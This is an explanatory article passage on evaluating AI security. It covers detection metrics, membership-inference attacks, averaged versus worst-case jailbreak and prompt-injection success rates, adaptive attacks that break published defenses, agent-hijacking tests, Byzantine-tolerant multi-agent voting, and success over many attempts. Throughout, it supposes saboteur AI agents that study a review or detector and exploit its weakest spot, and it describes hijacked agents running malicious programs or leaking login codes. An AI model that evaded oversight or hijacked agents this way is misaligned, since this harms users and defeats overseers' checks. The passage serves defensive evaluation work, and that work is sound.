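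Arp and colleagues recommend precision for rare events because it reflects the base rate, but warn that it is misleading when a test contains too many attacks. The true base rate of sabotage is usually unknown, so a tester can report the detection and false-alarm rates and calculate precision for several plausible base rates. Arp and colleagues also suggest calculating the AUC only up to the highest false-alarm rate that reviewers could handle, which would have separated detectors X and Y.

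### Finding out whose data trained a model

Research on membership inference went through a similar change. In these attacks, an outsider tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a clinic's patients, a correct guess could reveal that someone was treated there. Here the attacker runs the detector, so a detection is a training record that the attacker correctly identifies, and a false alarm is a record the attacker wrongly believes was in the training data.

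*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that average accuracy can't distinguish a dangerous attack from a harmless one. It compares two hypothetical attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Only the first can expose anybody with confidence.

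A real attack had almost the same problem as detector Y. It was good at identifying records that a model had not trained on, but useless for identifying those it had. The attack applies one error threshold to every record, on the assumption that a model makes smaller errors on records it trained on. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photos it rated least likely to be in the training data, it was always right. But among the 1% it rated most likely, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

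Carlini and colleagues therefore scored earlier attacks again by the share of members they found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| How the attack decides | Accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| One error threshold for all photos | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each photo | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about unusual photos only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
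| Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The new measure reverses the ranking of the three older attacks. The 2019 attack, which uses a separate threshold for each photo, beat two attacks from 2021 that had higher accuracy but found at most 0.1% of members.

LiRA, the researchers' own attack, came first on both measures. It trains many similar models, half of them with the record in question and half without, and looks at how well each group handles that record. It then calculates

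likelihood ratio = (probability of the target model's result if it trained on the record) / (probability of that result if it did not).

Neyman and Pearson proved that a threshold on this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate for any fixed false-alarm rate. LiRA only approximates the ratio, because it estimates both probabilities by fitting bell curves to a limited number of models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes detection at low false-alarm rates as the usual standard for such attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art when enough comparison models are available.

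### The most exposed records

The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is still an average over all the harmful outputs or, in a privacy test, over all the members of the training set. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show that this average can hide a complete failure for one person. Their example is a deliberately absurd privacy defense that publishes whether one person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else's. In a set of 50,000 records, this leak raises the average detection rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records makes the defense look safer, although that person still has no privacy.

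Real data can be almost as uneven. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training photos to measure each photo's risk separately. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed photo 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photos tended to be unusual, such as a boat on land or a picture of people labeled "truck".

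Few testers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones and trained only 64 models per defense. This resembles planting faults to test a review, except that the planted records should match the worst case instead of the typical one. Using the 500 most exposed real photos would not have worked because the risk falls quickly after the first few, which brought their average detection rate down to 63%.

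The researchers used this method to compare five privacy defenses. Measured detection rates rose by a factor of two to more than fifty, and the ranking of the defenses changed. One defense, which trains the final model only on artificial images instead of the private ones, appeared the most private on average but was the second worst for the most exposed records, with a detection rate of 72.2%. The new tests also used attacks tailored to two of the other defenses, so the choice of records doesn't explain every change in the ranking. But the researchers tested the artificial-image defense with ordinary LiRA both times, and the increase in its detection rate came from the planted records.

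### When two attacks tie on average

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example of a tie that disappears at low false-alarm rates. Its attack, also called ImpMIA, needs access to a model's parameters. In theory, training pushes these parameters toward a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. The attack estimates the weights and treats a large one as a sign that the example was used in training. The paper compares ImpMIA with GradNorm, a simpler attack that measures how strongly each photo would change the model if training continued.

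The attacks ImpMIA and GradNorm both had an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, ImpMIA found 2.76% of members and GradNorm found 0.11%, a 25-fold difference.

GradNorm's AUC was high partly because many of the non-members were easy to spot. They came from other photo collections, and the model's predictions on them were noticeably less confident. When all the photos came from the same collection, GradNorm's AUC was only 0.61. Similarly, a tester could raise a sabotage detector's AUC by adding thousands of obviously harmless outputs, without making the detector any better at finding sabotage.

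The low false-alarm rate also has a weakness, because it rests on very few mistakes. The test had 55,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.01% allows only five false alarms, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.02%. Golbari and colleagues averaged their results over five target models, and the gap between ImpMIA and GradNorm is much larger than the remaining error. A smaller gap measured on a single model would be weak evidence of a real difference.

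The ranking also depends on the threat model. ImpMIA did best when the attacker didn't know how the developer had trained the model. When the attacker knew this and all the photos came from the same collection, LiRA found 5.28% of members and ImpMIA found 1.48% at the same false-alarm rate.

### What changes when the target can react

The attackers in these privacy studies can choose which records to target, but the records don't change in response. A photo of a boat on land doesn't become harder to recognize because somebody is looking for it. A saboteur, however, produces the outputs that the detector has to judge, so it can favor whatever the detector misses.

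Suppose a detector catches 99% of nine kinds of harmful change and 10% of a tenth kind. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the average detection rate is 90.1%. A saboteur that discovers the weakness can make only the tenth kind of change and face a detection rate of 10%, even though the false-alarm rate is the same. A tester should therefore report the detection rate for each kind of harm separately, all at the same threshold, and pay most attention to the lowest.

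That minimum covers only the kinds of harm the tester thought to include. Aerni and colleagues had the same difficulty with their planted records, because the most exposed kind differed between defenses and they knew no systematic way to find it. One way to search for a sabotage detector's weak spot is to have someone attack the detector and adjust the attack after each failure.

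## Measuring against the strongest attack

Security researchers call an attack adaptive if it is tuned to the system under test. Testers usually try several attacks, adaptive or not, and must then combine the success rates. An average over attacks can hide the most dangerous one, just as an average over tasks can hide the few tasks that a saboteur spoils.

### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose a tester tries three attacks, P, Q and R, on two systems, C and D, running each attack once in each of five scenarios.

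| Scenario | Attacks that succeed against C | Attacks that succeed against D |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill | P | P and R |
| Answering an email | P | P |
| Editing a file | P | Q |
| Booking a trip | P | Q |
| Updating a program | None | R |

Three scores can summarize these results:

- Average over attacks: the number of successes divided by the number of attempts (scenarios × attacks).
- Best single attack: the success rate of whichever attack succeeds in the most scenarios.
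- Any attack: the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds.

| Score | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 4 / 15 = 27% | 6 / 15 = 40% |
| Best single attack | 4 / 5 = 80% | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| Any attack | 4 / 5 = 80% | 5 / 5 = 100% |

System C looks safer on the average and any-attack scores, but System D looks safer against the best single attack. C has one weakness that appears in almost every scenario, while D has several that each affect a few scenarios.

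The right score depends on the attacker. The average describes someone who picks an attack at random, which few attackers do. The best-attack score suits an outsider who must use the same attack everywhere, perhaps by planting the same text on thousands of websites. The any-attack score suits an attacker who can match the attack to the scenario or try every attack in turn. For example, a saboteur that has worked inside a system for months may well know which attack to use where.

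The any-attack score is at least as high as the best-attack score, which is at least as high as the average. It can't exceed the number of attacks times the average, because a scenario counts as broken only if at least one attack succeeds. If a developer publishes only an average of 10% over three attacks, the any-attack score could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding a fourth attack that never works would lower C's average from 27% to 20% and D's from 40% to 30%, without making either system safer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a real example, in which an average over eight attacks fell from 68.3% to 62.1% when it also included requests made without any attack.

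An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In the same study, the attack that ranked first under one way of judging success worked in 79 of 150 cases, but under another it worked in only 10. Luck can also inflate the top score. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and a tester tries each one in 100 scenarios, the highest measured rate will be about 58% on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another.

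### How far apart the scores can be

Most attacks have settings that the attacker can vary, and papers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured what this leaves out. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model do something that its developer trained it to refuse. For one family of attacks, they tried 36 settings on 100 harmful requests:

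| Target model | Average over settings | Best setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

All three scores rank these models in the same order, but the danger looks very different depending on which one is used. Llama-3.1-8B could look fairly safe by the average, and perhaps even by the best setting, although 43 of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one setting. A developer who blocked only the best setting would leave at least 26 of those requests open to attack.

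The choice of score can also change which attack looks stronger. Maple and colleagues tested a second family of attacks, with nine settings, on Mistral-7B. Its success rate was 39.7% averaged across settings, 69% for the best setting, and 88% when success with at least one setting counted. This family looks more than twice as effective as the one with 36 settings on the average, but weaker on the other two scores. The any-setting scores aren't quite comparable, since trying more settings gives an attacker more chances.

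Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. They put identical hostile text in one of two places that an agent reads, one of which is the usual choice in such tests. Moving the text reversed which model was more resistant in 35 of the 78 pairs. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in the usual place but gave in to an average of 29.4% in the other.

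Their published figures also include two models that the average ranks in the wrong order for a worst-case comparison. With the four simulated workplaces weighted equally, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time in the usual place and 6.8% in the other, an average of 30.8%. For Qwen3-32B the rates were 45.4% and 44.6%, an average of 45.0%. GPT-4.1 looks clearly safer on average, but an attacker who always used the more effective place would succeed more often against GPT-4.1 than against Qwen3-32B. The published rates aren't enough to compare the models on an any-attack score, which counts a scenario as broken if either attack succeeds, because they don't show how often both attacks broke the same scenario. That score could be anywhere from 55% to 62% for GPT-4.1 and from 51% to 76% for Qwen3-32B.

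Scoring each model on the worse of the two places, instead of the usual one, raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points on average, but the median increase was only 1.4 points. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. A tester can't know in advance which models will show such large increases.

### Defenses that failed against adaptive attacks

Researchers who work on image classifiers learned to distrust fixed tests years ago. By 2014 they knew that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how defenses appeared at leading conferences with good test results, and how other researchers then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures.

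Developers often trained or tested their defenses on a fixed set of altered images, and the defenses failed on new altered images. Generating new attacks throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers then repeated the old mistake. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses, which included added instructions, special training, filters and hidden checks. Published attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

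Some of their most useful results come from GPT-5 Mini, which they tested on 80 AgentDojo cases with and without seven defenses. They used both AgentDojo's standard attack and an automated search that could try up to 800 times per case:

| Defense | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
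| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The standard attack failed every time, even with no defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The adaptive search suggests that only some did. Protect AI made the agent much less useful without making it noticeably safer. However, the researchers left out some attack goals for that defense, so its 81% isn't strictly comparable.

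Nasr and colleagues conclude that added instructions, such as Spotlighting, make models no more robust. Their results for three models support this, but on a fourth, GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop is nearly four times its standard error. It could still partly reflect luck in the search, because results varied a lot between runs and the researchers ran only one search per case.

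Some defenses may do better. The researchers excluded systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside material, because most of the chosen attacks could not succeed against them. These systems, however, handle fewer kinds of task. Sakib and colleagues found a filter that reduced attack success to zero in both settings they tested, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

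### The CAISI hijacking tests

The US government's tests of agent hijacking show how much an attack success rate can change when attackers study the model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They developed them on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest, so the result doesn't depend on attacks that suited only the tasks used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated workplaces, which the two institutes had not used in development.

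The 57% average came from a second experiment with five attacker goals. Besides the harmless email and the ransom demand, these were running a malicious program, revealing a login code and sending personalized fraudulent emails to the user's contacts. Success rates differed widely between goals. Running a malicious program often succeeded, and it could let an attacker do many other kinds of damage. Taking large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because a single success would be serious.

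Finally, when CAISI attempted each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, because a model may respond differently to the same attack on different occasions. These results show that the assessment of a single model can change depending on whether evaluators use known or new attacks, whether they average results across goals or report them separately, and whether they try each attack once or 25 times. The model is now old, so the figures don't estimate the risk from current agents.

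### A guarantee against any behavior

Tests can only cover attacks that somebody has tried, but mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system will work whatever its hostile members do. The best-known example is Byzantine fault tolerance, named after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the story, several generals surround a city and have to agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors who tell different generals different things.

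With ordinary unsigned messages, n generals can tolerate f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four generals can therefore tolerate one traitor, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

The case of three generals shows where the limit comes from. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must act alike and, if the commander is loyal, follow the order. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But a treacherous commander could have given the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 would then receive the same messages and would still attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 would retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants would act differently.

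Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two correct reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. If a method let 3f generals tolerate f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f generals and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

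This is a worst-case guarantee because it covers everything that f traitors could do, including working together. It assumes that messages arrive unchanged and that recipients know who sent them and can tell when one is missing. It also requires a fixed list of members. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of multi-agent security that when agents can join a system or create new agents during a task, a limit on the share of hostile members means little without rules about who counts as a member.

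### Why agreement can still be harmful

Byzantine fault tolerance ensures that honest members act alike, even when the action is a bad one. If a loyal commander gives a disastrous order, every loyal lieutenant carries it out. Similarly, a team of honest agents could all approve a harmful code change because none of them noticed the flaw. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related problem in systems where a leader agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A majority can approve a poor answer from a hostile leader.

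An attacker can also exceed the limit on hostile members more easily when agents resemble one another. Suppose a team of seven agents can tolerate two saboteurs, and an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one agent. If these chances are independent, the attacker has about a 0.4% chance of taking over three or more. If all seven run on the same model and any attack that works on one works on all, the chance is 5%, about thirteen times as high. Yang and colleagues also warn that shared models and sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

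Ordinary conversation between agents doesn't provide the guarantee, because the agents aren't following a proven procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on one of the numbers they had started with. Agents using Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, agreed in 67.4% of their runs. The rate was 75.4% when their instructions didn't mention possible saboteurs and 59.1% when they did.

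Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents. Even one made agreement much less likely. When the group failed, it usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an improper result. Running out of time is better than approving a dangerous action, but a saboteur whose only goal was to stop the team from working would have succeeded. They tested only small models and one hostile strategy.

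*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that teams of language models can exceed the classical limit and give correct answers even when six of seven agents are malicious. The method gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. But the experiment set stronger models against weaker ones, on ten questions per task that the researchers chose because the weaker models tended to get them wrong. This shows that the method can find a strong model's answer among weak ones, which is much easier than resisting saboteurs that try to defeat it.

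Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a version that relies on agents' reports of their confidence by letting hostile agents claim complete confidence in wrong answers. On competition mathematics problems, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol started with every answer right. After six rounds of discussion with three saboteurs, the majority of the honest agents was right only 10% of the time.

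Under Lee and colleagues' own method, where each agent judges the others' answers for itself, the figure was 93.3%. Three saboteurs out of seven exceed the classical limit, but the result doesn't contradict it, because honest agents here can work out the correct answer themselves. In the Byzantine generals problem, which the limit comes from, a lieutenant has no way to work out what the commander said. The 93.3% comes from a test with a single hostile behavior, which targeted the older method's weakness. Nobody knows yet how the new method would do against saboteurs that adapt to it.

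### How hard the attacker should try

Critics of worst-case testing can fairly object that nobody ever observes the worst case. A tester measures only the strongest attack found so far, so apart from sampling error, a better attacker could do at least as well as the result. Nasr and colleagues accept that a test can never prove a defense is robust. In their view, the most a tester can do is try hard to break the defense and fail.

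Results also depend on who is attacking. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the participants with the team's automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while at least one participant succeeded on each of them. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and two others did worse than the search. A developer who hired only one of those two to test a system would have reported it as safer than a developer who ran the competition on the same system.

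The competition also shows the gap between an average score and an any-attack score. On each of the six models that used the MELON defense, at most 2.4% of submitted attacks succeeded. Many of the submissions probably came from inexperienced participants, whose failures lowered the average success rate without making the models any harder for an expert to attack.

An attacker with unlimited resources may be unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defense, not how much effort it would take. In some tests, the search also received a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might never see. A saboteur inside a company could be discovered after a single failed attempt. A defense that fails after 100 attempts may be good enough against an attacker who gets three. The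 researchers agree that filters have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

These objections are good reasons to publish a test's conditions along with its result. A claim such as "attacks succeeded in 47% of 80 cases" is much more informative if the developer adds that the attacker was an automated search that saw the agent's replies and could make 800 attempts per case. Readers can then judge whether the attackers they expect to face would be weaker or stronger.

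It also helps to report results at several attack budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this for image classifiers, with attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually made little progress after 100 to 200 attempts. The remaining cases may have been hard, or this kind of search may have reached its limit. People succeeded in every scenario, which suggests the second explanation.

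A tester can vary the attacker's knowledge in the same way. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B and succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defense, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. If testers publish both figures, buyers can see how much of the protection depends on secrecy. Here, secrecy lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

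The hypothetical systems A and B would also need such a test. B's advantage comes from a review that caught almost everything from one saboteur using one method. A saboteur that had studied the review might get far more past it.

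## Success when the attacker can try many times

An attack that fails 97 times in 100 is still a serious threat if the attacker can make 100 attempts. Testers therefore also measure success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds. The simple formula for this probability assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to attack, which they rarely are.

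### From one attempt to fifteen

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published at its release, includes results that can test this formula. One of its benchmarks for prompt injection, another name for agent hijacking, consists of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

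Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain the gap. If some are easy to attack and others almost impossible, many successes are repeats in scenarios the attacker has already broken. These repeats raise the single-attempt success rate without adding to the number of scenarios broken. The function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises more and more slowly as p grows, so its average over scenarios with different values of p can't exceed its value at the average p.

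Here are three invented sets of 40 scenarios, all with an average single-attempt rate of 3.1%:

| Attempts | All 40 at 3.1% | 9 at 13.8%, 31 at zero | 7 at 16.25%, 33 at 0.31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 22.5% | 56% |

Both unequal sets match Sol's two published rates but differ widely after 200 attempts. The two rates don't show which set is closer to the truth, so a developer who is worried about 200 attempts has to test that many.

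The same system card has results for that many attempts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each scenario in two settings. One was coding, and the other was a graphical interface, where the agent operates programs through their windows and buttons. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it acts) and no extra safeguards:

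| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in the coding and graphical interface scenarios, but the agent had weaknesses in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one graphical interface scenario. About 15 of the 2,800 graphical interface attempts succeeded, all in that scenario. A developer could prevent every known success in the graphical interface by fixing the weakness there, while fixing the coding weaknesses would take more work.

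When attempts are not independent, the attacker's overall chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts from the first attempt. An attacker who keeps repeating a message that the model always ignores gains nothing from more attempts, but one who learns from each failure may do better than predicted.

Allowing many attempts also magnifies judging errors. If a judge wrongly marks one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success, a perfectly secure system will appear to fail in 18% of scenarios after 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic's card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reported 16.5% for Opus 4.5 with 100 attempts, after Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected the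 grading. Other changes to the test may account for part of the difference.

### Results by setting and number of attempts

The Opus 4.6 card shows how much a verdict can depend on both. It gives these success rates for Shade, without extra safeguards:

| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | Graphical interface, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
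| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard thinking | 31.6% | 87.5% | 19.0% | 92.9% |

Opus 4.6 looks invulnerable in coding but easy to hijack in a graphical interface, partly because it faced a stronger attacker there. An older version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the graphical interface, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The older version also had a 0% success rate in the graphical interface against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts.

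With standard thinking in the graphical interface, Sonnet 4.5 is much harder to hijack than Opus 4.5 in one attempt, but Opus 4.5 does slightly better over 200. The percentages after 200 attempts match 12 broken scenarios out of 14 for Opus and 13 for Sonnet, so the reversal is weak evidence about which model is safer in the long run. It is better evidence that Sonnet's large lead disappears when the attacker can keep trying. Similarly, with extended thinking, Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by ten points on the first attempt, but the two tie after 200.

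The number of attempts sometimes makes no difference to how models rank. On the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. A single attempt was more likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol than 15 attempts were against Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites these figures as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

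In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on an enlarged version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 4.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% on the earlier version, and against Fable 5.1 in 1.0%. Almost all of the successes against Fable 5.1 were in graphical interfaces, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

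Fable 5.1 is therefore the safer of the two on this benchmark, but the same card's coding tests give a different answer. Shade again had 200 attempts per scenario, and Gray Swan also built a stronger version with longer training on more varied attacks:

| Model, extended thinking | Older Shade: attempts | Older Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
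| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and worse against the stronger one. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, does better than both against either attacker. Its lead against the stronger attacker is large on a typical attempt, but after 200 attempts the attacker has succeeded at least once in almost every scenario against all three models.

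Fable 5.1 did poorly against the older attacker because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests in this test. To prevent misuse, Anthropic's software sends requests that look like cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the software had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest.

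The handover affected Opus 5 too. The older attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July, without the handover, and 27 of 40 in September, with it. The handover was a precaution against a different danger, but it seems to have made the agent easier to hijack. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor released in November still sends flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 in most applications. A test of Fable 5.2 as customers use it will therefore also measure a mixture of models.

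VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic gave success rates for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the share that succeed rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google published no figure for Gemini 3, and Meta published one for a separate defense rather than for a model.

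OpenAI has since released more. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates in the company's own tests of attacks through outside material. They rank the versions in the opposite order from the 15-attempt results in the Opus 5 card:

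| Version | OpenAI's average rate | Within 15 attempts, Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Different attacks and scenarios may explain the reversal, so it isn't clear how much the number of attempts contributed. In principle, the number of attempts alone could cause it. If Sol's failures cluster in a few scenarios and Luna's are spread over many, Luna can fail less often per attempt and still fail in more scenarios within 15 attempts.

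OpenAI also describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer would want to know whether that holds when an attacker gets one attempt, 15 or 200.

### How success grows with more samples

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) worked out what determines an attacker's success when the attacker sends a model the same harmful request very many times.

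Let P be the probability that one answer to a given request is safe. All k answers are safe with probability Pᵏ. Averaging over requests, the probability of at least one unsafe answer is

success within k samples = 1 − E[Pᵏ].

This is the k-attempt formula with a separate probability for each request. When k is large, only requests with P close to the maximum matter. A request with P = 0.5 has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 samples, while one with P = 0.99 has an 82% chance.

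Call that maximum M. Suppose the share of requests with P of at least M(1 − ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^ν as ε approaches zero. A small ν means that many requests are about as safe as the safest ones. Halder and colleagues prove that for large k, the share of requests the attacker has not yet broken is approximately

C × Mᵏ / k^ν,

where C doesn't depend on k.

If M is 1, some requests are almost perfectly safe. The term Mᵏ is then always 1, and the unbroken share falls slowly, as a power of k. If M is below 1, every request has some minimum risk on each attempt, and the share falls exponentially.

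For example, suppose P is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unbroken share is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 samples and 1% after 99. If P is instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the share is 0.9ᵏ/(k + 1), which is 3.9% after 9 samples but only about three in ten million after 99. The average chance that a single answer is safe is similar in the two cases (50% and 45%), so results from the first attempt are a poor guide to results after many.

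Halder and colleagues repeatedly sampled several Llama and OLMo models with and without added text designed to overcome the models' refusals. Without the text, the attacker's success rate grew slowly with more attempts, as a power law predicts. The share of requests that the model had refused every time dropped much faster when the text was added to weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to the slow pattern.

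The judge in the experiments with Llama and OLMo was another language model. If it sometimes misclassified a refusal as a harmful answer, no request could look perfectly safe, and the results would show an exponential fall. But growth was slow with the same judge when the added text was absent, so errors can explain the difference only if that text made them more common. The theory also assumes repeated samples of one fixed request. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal, because rewriting changes P.

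### One success or success every time

Researchers who test capable agents use the k-attempt formula too, but there a high value is good. They write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. With independent runs and a success rate of p on each,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8), but only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). Pass@8 suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check each attempt, while a company whose agent has to handle eight refunds in a row without a mistake is better served by pass^8.

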